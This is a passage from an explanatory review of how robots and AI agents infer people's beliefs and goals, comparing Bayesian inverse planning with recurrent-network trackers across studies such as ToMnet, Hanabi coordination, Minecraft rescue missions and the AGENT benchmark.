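The last row weakens the case for planning, at least for beliefs. A simple formula linking movement toward a spot with a belief about what was there predicted the belief ratings as well as the full model did. But its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, and it needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and another 48 for the second. The full model predicted all three kinds of judgement well using the same mechanism.

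All of these scores measure agreement with other people's attributions. The triangle had no beliefs, so there was no right answer to compare with, and a correlation of 0.78 means that the model's inferences roughly match onlookers' guesses. If onlookers share a mistaken theory of how people behave, a model that fits them well will reproduce the mistake. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that people may expect others to act rationally in settings where people don't. Tau has the same limitation because the researchers fitted it to the ratings (2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second), so it describes how reliable onlookers expect the walker to be. They also left five scenarios out of the analysis because no rational walker would have behaved that way, but a household robot can't exclude the irrational behavior it encounters.

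An assistant needs an estimate that matches what its own user believes. The direct way to check the estimate is to ask the user, as Kolb and Feigh did when they paused their cooking game.

### From hindsight to live tracking

In the food-truck scenario, the student reveals the most about their beliefs near the end, when they turn back toward the Korean truck. Both the participants and the model drew weaker conclusions when the animation stopped while the student was behind the building. In the kitchen, the equivalent moment is when the person opens B, finds no mug and turns to A. By then the robot can be fairly sure that the person had expected the mug to be in B, but the person no longer needs to be told that it isn't there.

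Bühler and Weisswange (2019), in *Online inference of human belief for cooperative robots*, therefore estimate the belief while the person is still acting. (Bühler also publishes as Buehler.) The version that Buehler and Weisswange set out in 2020 summarises the estimate as a Dirichlet distribution, the format later used in the sushi task, and revises it in two ways:

- **Predicting from perception.** The software updates sample beliefs with what the person has just been able to observe and with any changes that the person knows their own action caused.
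- **Correcting from action.** When the person does something, the software weights each sample by the softmax probability of that action, as in the mug calculation.

After each revision, moment matching refits the distribution to the samples. In the mug example, the step toward B changes the fitted parameters from 0.67 for each cupboard to about 0.79 for A and 2.31 for B. The estimate now favors B, and the parameters' larger sum means the robot is less uncertain about what the person believes.

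The two kinds of evidence can conflict. When the mug stood on an open shelf, the robot estimated a 70% chance that the person had noticed it. If the person then steps toward B, that estimate drops to about 4% with tau at 4, but only to about 60% with tau at 0.5. The robot can use an action to infer that a person looked at something without taking it in, which gaze data alone would not show, but only if the person reliably acts on what they know.

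Actions give only occasional evidence of what a person believes. Someone who stirs a pot for five minutes gives no clue about where they think the mug is, so during that time the robot can rely only on perception.

Buehler and Weisswange demonstrated the method in 2020 with a simulated person in a small maze. The person may be wrong about their position and direction, whether a door is open, and which of two places is the goal. That makes 352 combinations, which the software splits into three independent groups and tracks with 100 samples. The simulated person updates beliefs and plans much as the tracker assumes, so the demonstration doesn't test whether the method fits real people.

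The earlier work, a 2018 conference paper by Bühler and Weisswange, did involve people. They designed a task for a person and a robot in which each partner's knowledge could vary, and tested the tracker on the recorded behaviour. They report that it predicted the person's next action reasonably well and gave insight into whether the person was aware of the situation. Predicting the next action is a better test than matching onlookers' judgments, because it compares the prediction with what the person actually did. It still doesn't confirm the belief, since a tracker can predict the right action from a wrong estimate of what the person believes.

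*Theory of mind and information relevance in human centric human robot cooperation* (Bühler, 2022) extends the approach with a more efficient filter based on linearisation, which replaces a complicated update with a straight-line approximation near the current estimate. Bühler concludes from two collaborative tasks with human participants that the robot can detect when a person is unaware of something important.

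### A false belief or a different goal

The person walking to cupboard B may simply want a plate. Any number of mental states could explain the same behaviour equally well, as Pöppel (2023) states in *Models for Satisficing Mentalizing*. More computing power doesn't help to choose between these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour.

In the mug example, suppose everyone knows the plates are in B, and the person is equally likely to want the mug or a plate. With tau at 4, someone who wants a plate steps toward B with probability 0.982, whatever they believe about the mug. Someone who wants the mug does so with probability 0.5, averaged over the three candidate beliefs. After seeing a step toward B, the robot should put the probability that the person wants a plate at 0.66. Its estimate of the probability the person assigns to the mug being in A falls only from 0.5 to 0.42,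 because the person probably wants a plate, and in that case the step is no evidence of where they think the mug is.

A robot that assumes the person wants the mug would arrive at 0.25 from the same step, and would then attribute a false belief to someone who knows where everything is. Conversely, a robot that assumes the person wants the plate will never notice that the person is looking for the mug in the wrong place. It is safer to keep a weight for every combination of goal and belief, as Baker and colleagues do.

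Additional evidence can separate the two explanations:

| What the robot knows | Estimated human probability for A |
|---|---|
| A step toward B; mug and plate equally likely goals | 0.42 |
| The same step, while the person is making coffee, so that the mug is 95% likely to be the goal | 0.28 |
| The same step, after the person says they want the mug | 0.25 |
| The person then opens B, leaves the plates and turns to A | 0.26, for the belief before opening B |

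Knowing the task provides most of the information needed to infer the person's belief, and it requires no extra effort from them. This is one reason belief tracking is easier in a recipe or an assembly job than in a living room. Speech can also settle the question. "I'm getting my mug" reveals the goal, and "my mug should be in here", said in front of B, reveals the belief as well. Watching the person for longer works without prior knowledge of the task, but in this case it settles the question only after the person has seen that B contains no mug.

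Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi (2023), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction*, built a robot experiment in which the same behavior can come from a false belief or from not wanting an object. They restaged the infant helping study by Buttelmann and colleagues with the robot Pepper in the infant's place. A "searcher" puts a red ball in one of two boxes, a "tricker" moves it to the other, and the searcher then stands beside the original box. If the searcher was out of the room during the switch, the robot should infer a false belief and point to the box with the ball. If the searcher watched the switch, the robot should infer that they don't want the ball.

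The researchers first tested the model on 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to a box. They varied how often the searcher missed the switch and how often the searcher wanted the toy. The model attributed false beliefs at about the rate at which they occurred. Matching this rate is a weak measure, since coin tosses would also match a true rate of 50%, but the agreement held as the rate changed. The model accurately inferred what the searcher wanted when the searcher stood next to a box. It was less accurate over the whole sequence, because a searcher's position in the middle of the room gives little evidence of what they want. When the searcher wanted the toy half the time, the model judged them interested less than 40% of the time.

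Two people then acted out both stories in front of the real robot. The robot inferred a false belief when the searcher had left the room and a true belief when the searcher had stayed. This shows that the software can run on a robot with cameras, but the actors followed a script and the paper reports no user study. The robot also had fewer explanations to choose from than the infants, who could suppose that the adult wanted the empty box open for some other reason. Its model contained only "wants the toy" and "does not want the toy", so it could only say that the searcher had lost interest. Inverse planning can choose only among the goals and beliefs it is given, and if the real reason is missing, it will attribute the nearest available one to the person.

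*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025), a larger study with some of the same researchers, looked at how users perceive such a robot. In it, 110 people worked online with a simulated robot that was tidying away a ball and a teddy bear. Participants saw where the toys were. Fog then covered the room, the toys changed places, and the participants told the robot which side to start on. One version of the robot considered both what the participant believed and which toy they wanted. When it found the wrong toy, it explained that someone seemed to have moved the toys and asked whether to pick this one up or go to the other. Other versions considered only the belief, only the desire, or neither.

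Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that considering both makes the robot's behaviour more transparent and reduces misunderstandings. The study supports the claim that responding to a false belief is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that a robot can detect one. Every participant had seen the same room before the same switch, so the robot never had to tell a mistaken user from an informed one.

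### Judging statements about belief

Inverse planning, as described so far, outputs a set of weights, but people usually talk about beliefs in words, as in "she thinks it's in B" or "he isn't sure". To use such a statement about someone, or to explain its own estimate, a robot needs a way to connect the words to the weights.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied this with a maze game in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024). A player tries to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour, which may be inside a closed box. The player knows what the boxes contain, but the people watching don't. Across 18 scenarios, 100 participants judged which gem the player was after and how likely it was that statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" were true.

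The model gives every combination of goal and box contents a weight, multiplies the weight by the probability of each observed move, and adds up the weights of the combinations in which the statement holds. Its results correlated with participants' ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A version in which the player always moves physically closer to the gem, without planning to fetch keys first, correlated at no more than 0.19 for either.

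One scenario shows how a longer sequence of actions can help distinguish a player's goal from their beliefs. The player picks up a red key, which only one gem requires, so the goal is clear. That gem also requires a blue key, so when the player then walks past box 1, both the participants and the model infer that the player doesn't believe there is a blue key in it. If the player hadn't picked up the red key first, walking past the box could have meant that they wanted a different gem.

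This version can't represent a false belief because the player knows everything. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) let the player be unsure or mistaken about where the keys are. Each candidate belief is a probability distribution over the possible contents of the boxes, and the player rules out possibilities by opening boxes.

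A language model translates each English sentence into a formula that compares the player's probability with a threshold. "Believes" requires a probability of at least 0.75, "must" requires 0.95 and "might" requires 0.20. The researchers fitted these thresholds to people's ratings. In the kitchen example, "the person believes the mug is in B" is true only under the first candidate, which gives B a probability of 0.9. After the step toward B, that candidate has a weight of 0.64.

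People would probably rate the statement higher than that. In both maze studies, Ying and colleagues found that ratings reflect how much evidence there is for a statement, largely regardless of how likely it was beforehand. Their models therefore start each statement at 50%, which in the kitchen gives 0.78 instead of 0.64. The higher figure is a good prediction of how strongly an onlooker would endorse the statement, but a robot deciding whether to act should use the lower one, because it includes what the robot knew before the step.

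In the second study, one group of participants wrote statements about what the player believed at the end of each of 20 scenarios and what they had believed at the start. Two other groups, 198 people in all before exclusions, rated a selection of them. The table shows how well the full model and two reduced versions correlated with the ratings:

| Model | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs | All statements |
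|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Player doesn't plan to fetch keys | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Player always knows the truth | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Assuming that the player is fully informed did no harm in the first study, but it almost eliminates the correlation once the player can be wrong. The reduced version that ignores planning does moderately well on current beliefs, because seeing an empty box changes a belief in the same way whatever the player's plan. It fails on initial beliefs, because a viewer can infer those only from where the player chose to go.

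The model also handles degrees of belief. In one scenario, the player walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty and comes back toward box 3. At first, both people and the model infer that the player probably thinks box 3 is empty. After the player turns around, they become less confident of this, and they also revise their estimate of what the player believed at the start, though less sharply. The player may have been sure at the start that box 3 was empty, or may only have thought box 2 was the better choice.

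As in the food-truck experiments, the players were animated figures, so the ratings come from onlookers, and the model has not been tested against a real person's own account of what they believed.

Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of candidates grows. Ying and colleagues kept it manageable by building each candidate belief from three equal units of probability, so each possibility has a probability of 0, one third, two thirds or 1. They also simplified the planning by scoring each move on the average length of the shortest route to the goal, taken over the states the player considers possible. Even so, the scenarios, with at most three boxes each, involved between 120 and 5,940 combinations of goal, box contents and belief. The smallest took about a tenth of a second per observed action on a laptop-class processor, and the largest took about 20 seconds, which is too slow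 to keep up with a person opening cupboards in a kitchen.

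## Recurrent networks as belief trackers

Exact inverse planning can take 20 seconds per action because it goes through every combination of goal and belief each time the person does something. A recurrent neural network does most of this computation during training. Afterwards it processes each new observation with a fixed amount of arithmetic, which is usually fast enough to keep up with a person in a kitchen. But it needs a great many training examples, and any estimate it forms of the person's belief is hard to interpret.

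### A list of numbers that changes at every step

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state or h, from one moment to the next. At each step it combines the old h with the new observation x:

new h = f(old h, x).

A second function turns h into an output, such as the probability that the person will open cupboard B next. Both functions contain adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on recorded sequences, compares its outputs with the right answers, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights, which encode what the network has learned about people in general, stay fixed. Only h changes, as it stores information about this person from the last few minutes.

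In a simple version of the mug example, h can be a single number. Suppose the robot considers only two candidate beliefs, in which the person gives cupboard A a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. With tau at 4, a step toward B is about 24.5 times as probable if the person gives A 0.1 as it is if they give it 0.9. Let h start at 0, add 3.2 (the natural logarithm of 24.5) whenever the person chooses B, and subtract 3.2 whenever they choose A. Then

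probability that the person expects the mug in B = 1 / (1 + exp(−h)).

After one step toward B this comes to 0.96, which matches Bayes' rule. A recurrent network that learned this rule would be a Bayesian tracker. But it could equally well store −h/2 and correct for that in its output function, or spread the number over a hundred entries that also encode other things. Its predictions would be the same, but nobody looking at the list would find a probability in it.

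Real trackers also have to hold on to information for a long time. If the person left the room before the robot moved the mug, that still matters ten minutes later. A common design, the gated recurrent unit or GRU, handles this with a gate z between 0 and 1 for each entry of h:

new h = (1 − z) × old h + z × proposed new value.

The network computes the gate z from the previous hidden state h and the new observation. An entry of h keeps its value while its gate stays near 0, no matter how much else happens.

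### Why h can stand in for a belief estimate

A summary of the past is called a sufficient statistic if it predicts the future as well as the full record does. For a tracker of someone's actions, this means

p(future actions | h) = p(future actions | everything observed so far).

An exact estimate of the person's beliefs and goals has this property if the model of the person is right. A network that predicts as well as possible must therefore carry at least the part of that information that affects its predictions.

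This includes some distinctions that don't change the prediction of the next action. For the robot, the chance that the person steps toward B is 0.5 both when the person is torn between the cupboards and when the person is confident in one but the robot can't tell which. The chance of two independent choices of B in a row, however, is 0.25 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. A network that must also predict the second choice therefore needs to distinguish the two cases in h.

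Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether this happens in practice. Their agents walked down a corridor of 50 squares and turned left or right at the end to find a treasure, relying on a clue seen only at the start. The researchers measured how many bits of information h carried about the exact Bayesian belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a maximum of about 6.7, and none with less than 5 bits earned the full reward. When the researchers added random quantities unrelated to the treasure, h carried less information about them as training progressed.

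These agents were alone, so the belief in question was their own belief about the maze. The argument extends to a partner if the partner's belief counts as one of the hidden facts, but h will then keep that belief only as far as the training target depends on it. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal:

| Training target | What the designer needs | What the network provides |
|---|---|---|
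| The person's next action | Recordings of behaviour | Predictions of behaviour, with any belief estimate hidden in h |
| Labelled beliefs | Recordings, plus what the person believed at each moment | Explicit probabilities, but only for the kinds of belief that had labels |
| Team reward | A task to practise with a partner, and a score | Useful actions, with only the information in h that raises the score |

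### Predicting what someone will do next

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to watch artificial agents and predict their behaviour. The agents were also neural networks, and they moved around 11-by-11 mazes. Each earned a reward for reaching a star and then another for collecting its favourite of four coloured objects. ToMnet saw the whole maze, but the agents saw at most part of it.

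ToMnet has three parts:

- The **character network** reads four earlier episodes of the same agent and compresses them into eight numbers, which can capture lasting traits such as the agent's favourite object.
- The **mental-state network** is recurrent. It reads the current episode up to the present and produces a grid of numbers that can capture what the agent has seen so far.
- The **prediction network** combines both summaries with the current maze. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will collect and the squares it will visit.

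No part of this version of ToMnet is trained to predict beliefs. The loss for the next action is −log p(true action), so it is lower when ToMnet gave a higher probability to what the agent did. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested ToMnet on agents that were not in its training data, including some that were blind or had no memory. The percentages below are the geometric mean probabilities that ToMnet gave to the true action, calculated from the loss.

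| What ToMnet used | Next-action loss | Typical probability of true action | Loss for objects collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current maze only | 1.12 | 33% | 0.36 |
| Maze and mental-state network | 0.98 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Maze and character network | 0.86 | 42% | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.73 | 48% | 0.14 |

Knowing the agent's character was more useful than knowing what had happened in the current episode, especially for predicting which object it would collect. The mental-state network still improved next-action predictions, and ToMnet relied on it. Swapping in a different agent's mental-state summary raised the loss from 0.73 to 1.20, higher than the loss from using the maze alone.

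The false-belief test used agents that could remember what they had seen but saw only the 5 by 5 squares around them. An agent saw its favourite object, then had to walk away from it to reach the star. When the agent reached the star, the four objects sometimes swapped places. If the favourite object's original square was within two squares of the agent, the agent saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back. If it was farther away, the agent still headed for the old location. ToMnet predicted both patterns, even though its input always showed the swap.

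ToMnet did not learn a sharp limit to what an agent could see. Across naturally occurring episodes, it predicted that distant swaps would affect the agents somewhat more than they did. This is a mild form of the error young children make about Maxi, because some information that only the observer has influences its prediction.

A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a more sceptical account. It tested a successor called ToMnet-N and attributed its success mainly to patterns in the training data, about a tenth of which consisted of false-belief scenarios. There is some evidence against this explanation for the original ToMnet. When Rabinowitz and colleagues retrained it on episodes without swaps, its predictions in the false-belief test followed the same pattern as before. It had presumably learned from ordinary episodes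 that agents don't react to things they haven't seen. That is still a regularity in the data, but it is the right one for tracking beliefs, and it carried over to a situation missing from training.

A robot with such a network could detect that the person is likely to open B while the mug is in A. It could not determine whether they expect to find the mug in B or want a plate, unless h happens to distinguish these cases and someone finds a way to read it.

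### Learning from labelled beliefs

The direct way to get a readable belief is to make it a training target. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, as probabilities over the 121 squares plus the possibility that it was gone. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from behaviour alone. It correctly predicted that agents with a narrower view would hold false beliefs more often.

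The reports were a side output and did not cause the agents' actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method will scale in this form, because it needs access to other people's beliefs during training, and nobody can label everything a person believes.

In *Sequential Theory of Mind Modeling in Team Search and Rescue Tasks*, Li, Le and colleagues labelled a single belief in real people. Teams of three searched a collapsed office building in the video game Minecraft, with 15 minutes to rescue as many of 55 victims as possible. They could leave numbered markers outside rooms. The experimenters gave one member of each team a different legend from the other two, without telling the team. In legend A, marker 1 meant "no victim" and marker 2 meant "regular victim", and legend B reversed these meanings. A rescuer using legend B would walk past a room where a teammate using legend A had marked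 a victim.

The tracker works in four steps:

1. A language model flags messages about the markers, such as a question about what number 1 means. On new teams, 81% of the messages it flagged really were about markers.
2. These messages divide the mission into intervals. The tracker assumes that nobody changes their legend without talking about it, so each rescuer's belief stays constant within an interval.
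3. For each interval, the software counts 12 kinds of revealing behaviour. Someone who sees a regular victim and then puts down a 2 is probably using legend A.
4. A GRU reads the 12 counts, updates h, and outputs whether the rescuer is using legend A, legend B or something else.

The experimenters coded the correct answers by hand. The GRU trained on 12 missions and was right 70.5% of the time on four others. Few results in this field concern what real people believed, but this score is hard to judge, partly because Li and colleagues report no score for always guessing the most common legend. They conclude that the network performs at a human level by comparing it with online observers who watched recordings of the same four missions and whose majority vote was right 58.5% of the time. But the observers had to identify the legend each rescuer had received at the start, while the network had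 to identify the one each rescuer was currently using, which may be easier once a team has agreed on a common legend.

The network also reads one rescuer's actions at a time, so it cannot represent what Red thinks Blue's markers mean.

### Learning from the team's score

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They build five coloured piles in numerical order, for a maximum score of 25, and can spend a limited number of tokens on hints such as "these two cards are red". A good player considers why a teammate chose a particular hint, so forming beliefs about one's own cards requires a model of what the teammate sees and intends.

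In *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu and Foerster (2019) trained recurrent networks to play Hanabi using only the team's score as the target. Hu and Foerster start from the same Bayesian calculation as inverse planning and apply it to the possible histories of the game.

Exact beliefs require a lot of computation, and using them to choose actions leads to beliefs about beliefs, which require even more. Hu and Foerster therefore let the recurrent network learn its own summary in its hidden state h, though they say this summary is unlikely to recover exact beliefs.

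Their main contribution addresses a training problem. Players learning by trial and error must sometimes make random moves, which make hints less informative. Suppose a player gives her first card a 10% chance of being playable, and her teammate would give a particular hint only if it is. The hint should make her certain that the card is playable. If the teammate instead half the time picks one of 20 actions at random, the hint raises the probability to only 70%. A low tau weakens the evidence in the same way.

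The Simplified Action Decoder has each player choose two actions per turn during training. The game carries out the first, which may be random. Teammates see both that action and the second, which is the move the player currently considers best. After training, players stop making random moves, so the two actions are the same and teammates no longer need to see the second.

With five players, this raised the average score from 21.18 to 22.06. With two players, it made almost no difference (23.83 and 23.87). In one variant, the network also had to predict properties of the hidden cards, which is a form of labelled belief. This raised the average score in two-player games, where the best network averaged 24.08, but lowered it with three to five players. Training on a belief target can therefore interfere with learning from the reward.

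All of these scores come from networks playing with copies of themselves, which share the same conventions. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 networks trained with the Simplified Action Decoder that differed only in their random starting points. They averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves but 6.26 with one another. One network may use a green hint to mean "play your rightmost card" while another uses a yellow hint for this, so each misinterprets the other's hints.

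Current methods still have this problem. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning scored an average of 24.66 in three-player games with themselves and 7.18 with an unfamiliar bot. An h that summarizes beliefs very well with one partner can be badly wrong with another, which matters for a household robot because its partner will not have trained with it.

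Varying the partners during training helps. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a GRU agent to make soup with many artificial partners, some quicker at preparing ingredients and others at serving. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, and was trained only to maximize the amount of soup. The researchers could still predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state h with a linear classifier, and the predictions became more accurate as the episode went on. The agent also worked well with partners it hadn't met in training.

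When the agent couldn't assign the jobs, its hidden state h held much less information about the partner's speed. The experiment concerns the partner's ability rather than their beliefs, but it fits what Lambrechts and colleagues found about irrelevant quantities. A robot that learns from reward alone and can't speak or show anything has little incentive to track a person's false belief, because it cannot correct it.

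### Putting the belief back in

Two designs keep the neural network but give it an explicit belief to learn. Muglich and colleagues call their approach generalized belief learning. They argue that reward is too weak a signal to produce a good belief summary, while the exact calculation requires knowing how the partner plays. In a simulator, however, the hidden cards are known. They therefore trained a network to predict these cards from the moves so far, using games played by 6 or 12 different networks. (Theirs is a transformer, which rereads the whole history at each step instead of carrying an h forward.)

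The belief model's predictions for games played by a network missing from its training data were nearly as good as those of a model trained on that network. The researchers then trained a new player on six artificial partners and tested it with seven unfamiliar ones, also artificial. The player averaged 10.29 points without the belief model and 12.36 with it as an extra input. The higher score is about twice the 6.26 that the original networks scored with one another, but only half of what they scored with their own copies.

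In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) represented beliefs about another player's beliefs. During training, an agent runs its own network on the other player's observations to work out what it would have believed in the other's place, much as the robot Leonardo did with its partner's viewpoint. It then learns to predict that belief from its own observations alone, since these are all it will have after training.

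The predicted belief is a group of samples, and a small game shows why one sample is not enough. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Player 1 listens and sometimes hears it growl, which reveals the door. Player 2, who is farther away, hears the growl but can't tell where it comes from, and has to guess whether player 1 will open a door or keep listening. Player 1 is certain of the tiger's location after a growl and unsure after silence, but a single sample of player 1's belief is "left" half the time in both cases, so player 2 can't use it to tell whether player 1 is certain.

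Ten samples drawn together separate the cases. After a growl, all ten are "left" with a probability of 0.5. After silence, that probability is about 0.001. The Dirichlet parameters (50, 50) and (0.1, 0.1) expressed the same distinction for the mug. In the experiment, agents that learned from ten samples solved the game, and those that learned from one failed.

Moreno and colleagues' main test was a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting items. Agents with a belief model scored higher than agents with the same network but no belief target, and modelling the opponent's beliefs raised scores further. Agents that learned to predict the opponent's actions and observations did poorly, which suggests that a prediction target helps most when it singles out the facts that matter. But the opponents were artificial and had opposing interests, so the result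 is only weak evidence about helping a person. Each extra level of belief also multiplies the number of samples, so the computation required grows steeply.

### From artificial partners to people

Of the systems described here, only the marker tracker was trained and tested on the beliefs of real people. A few Hanabi studies come closer to this than the rest, but they don't measure people's beliefs.

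*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) trained agents to avoid arbitrary conventions and found that these agents could also play with humans. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides stand-ins for human players, built from more than 100,000 human games. Both papers concern how well a team plays, and a good score doesn't show that the agent has estimated anyone's beliefs correctly.

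The main obstacle is the amount of data. ToMnet's training used 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16), whereas the marker tracker had 12 missions with three rescuers each. A simulator generates labels automatically, but people have to supply theirs by answering questions. If a 15-minute mission paused every 30 seconds for two questions, as Kolb and Feigh's cooking game did, it would yield about 60 labels per person. Collecting 32 million would take more than half a million such sessions.

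Experimenters can get some labels without interrupting anyone by creating the belief themselves. In the rescue missions, they knew what each rescuer thought the markers meant at the start because they had handed out the legends. Moving a mug while its owner is out of the room also gives a label, but it is reliable only until the owner has had a chance to notice the move.

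## Bayesian and recurrent trackers compared

Comparing two trackers requires knowing what the person believed, which researchers can't measure directly. Instead, they pause the task to ask the person, induce a belief, simulate the person, or ask onlookers what they think the person believes. Each method leaves something unmeasured, which is one reason the published scores are hard to compare.

### Stopping the task to ask

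The oldest of these methods, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), comes from aviation. Mica Endsley proposed it in 1988. An experimenter freezes a flight simulator, blanks the displays and asks the pilot about the current situation. The pilot scores points for answers that match the simulator. A belief tracker should instead score points for predicting the pilot's answer, right or wrong, which makes the pilot's mistakes the most useful part of the data.

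*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews that cover at least 477 studies. Of the 38 measurement tools it found, SAGAT and related techniques had the most extensive evidence of validity, but there were concerns about their usability. SAGAT freezes the task to ask questions, which interrupts the activity under study. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) adds that freezing is hard to build into real-world exercises. It also yields few answers. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), an experiment with a robot, the researchers stopped each session three times, whited out the participant's headset display and asked six questions, half of them about the robot, for a total of 18 answers per person.

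These answers leave out whatever the person believed between freezes and anything the experimenter didn't ask about. Multiple-choice questions also don't record confidence, so someone who gives cupboard A a probability of 0.55 picks the same answer as someone who gives it 0.95. And a person who has just answered a question about the mug will probably start looking for it. Kolb and Feigh, who used SAGAT in their cooking game, excluded participants who got every question wrong. This removes people who ignored the task, but it may also remove some of the people whose beliefs were most often false.

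In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) questioned both members of a team as they played Minecraft. Each pair had to make a target material by mining and combining blocks. In most games each player knew only part of the recipe, so they had to share what they knew by text chat. Every 75 seconds a pop-up asked each player three questions: whether someone had already made a certain material, whether someone knew how to make one, and what someone was making at that moment. The questions were paired, so that while one player said whether they had made blue wool, the other said whether they thought their partner had. The study had 29 participants, who played 100 games with about four rounds of questions in each.

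The researchers then gave a neural network one player's video, chat and part of the recipe, and had it predict the other player's answers. They tried a recurrent network and a transformer, and scored both with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Question | Possible answers | Best recurrent network | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the material been made? | 3 | 0.456 | 0.536 |
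| Does the partner know how to make it? | 3 | 0.490 | 0.491 |
| What is the partner making now? | 21 | 0.085 | 0.076 |

Human players did far better on the last question. Their answers matched about 12% of the time at the start of a game and over 60% by the end, while the network's match rate stayed low throughout. The scores are also unstable. On the question about knowledge, the best recurrent network scored 0.69 on the tuning games and 0.49 on the test games, with about 20 games in each set, so small differences between the two designs mean little. Bara and colleagues did not test a Bayesian tracker. Most of their questions concern what the partner is doing or knows how to do, and few would reveal a false belief about where something is.

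### Simulated people and onlookers

With a simulated person, the researcher can look up the belief in the program at any moment. Kolb and colleagues scored their household tracker this way. They paired objects of the same type on the estimated map and the simulated person's own map to minimize the total distance between pairs, then averaged that distance. Two identical spoons that swap places therefore count as no error. The researchers also measured how wrong the simulated person was about the house. This check is necessary because a tracker that simply copies the robot's map will also score well if the person already knows where everything is. Testing with a simulated person can't show whether real people notice and remember things as the program does.

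Bayesian models are usually judged by how closely they match the judgments of human observers. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) point out that the simulations of ToMnet, a neural observer model, did not include even this comparison. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time*, Zhang, Wu and Jokinen showed ten people a series of pictures in which a robot drove to one of two charging stations, and asked them to rate which station it preferred. A Bayesian model that had not been fitted to these ratings reproduced them well (R² = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match), but its estimates were more cautious than people's. The comparison doesn't show whether this difference arose because people were overconfident or because the model's estimates were too cautious.

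Observers can also be wrong. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021), observers annotated 12 rescue missions in which one of three players had received a different legend for the team's markers. They identified that player no more often than chance, so a tracker that agreed with them perfectly would have done no better.

### One planted belief, two trackers

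Soares and colleagues built a Bayesian tracker, ToMCAT, for this task. Li and colleagues trained a recurrent marker tracker for missions with the same two legends, so the two systems can be compared almost directly, which is unusual.

ToMCAT checks once a second whether a victim is in a player's field of view. It assumes that the player notices every visible victim and remembers it for about five seconds. When the player puts down marker 1 or 2, the software updates its estimates of which legend the player received and which legend the team has adopted. The designers also built in the fact that exactly one player has legend B, so evidence that player 1 has legend A makes players 2 and 3 each more likely to have legend B.

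In cross-validation on 52 missions, repeatedly training on some and testing on the rest, ToMCAT picked the right player 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. But on the 12 annotated missions its accuracy was 41%, or about five missions correct, compared with four for the observers.

The recurrent tracker's 70.5% is higher than ToMCAT's score, but it was measured on a different task. The recurrent tracker identified the legend each rescuer was currently using, on different missions, and it used messages between teammates, which ToMCAT ignored. None of the studies described here tested a Bayesian and a recurrent tracker on the same people's beliefs in the same cooperative task, so they don't show which would work better for the problem a household assistant faces.

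### Goals and costs in AGENT

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) compares the two approaches directly, using animations of simple shapes instead of people. Its method comes from infant research. A model is first shown how an agent moves, for example jumping a wall to reach one object when another is also available. It is then shown two videos of the same agent, one consistent with the earlier behavior and one not. The model passes if it rates the inconsistent video as more surprising. The tests cover which object the agent prefers, whether it takes efficient paths, what obstacle a screen might be hiding, and how much effort an object is worth to the agent.

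The Bayesian entry rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, tries out different values for the objects and different costs of movement, and plans a path for each combination. It scores each combination by

p(observed path | combination) = exp(−0.2 × distance between the planned and observed paths).

The other entry extends ToMnet and learns to predict paths from examples. Both received the exact positions of all objects. Individual people score 91%, and guessing scores 50%.

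| Training examples | Bayesian planner | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All types of test | 96% | 90% |
| One type of test left out | 94% | 65% |
| One of the four scenarios left out | 94% | 71% |

The network did worst when the researchers trained it without the tests in which an agent passes through a solid wall. It then ranked only 5% of those pairs correctly, nearly always rating the impossible path as less surprising than the normal one. Even with full training, it relied partly on shortcuts. In two types of test, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, and the network used this cue instead of inferring which object the agent preferred.

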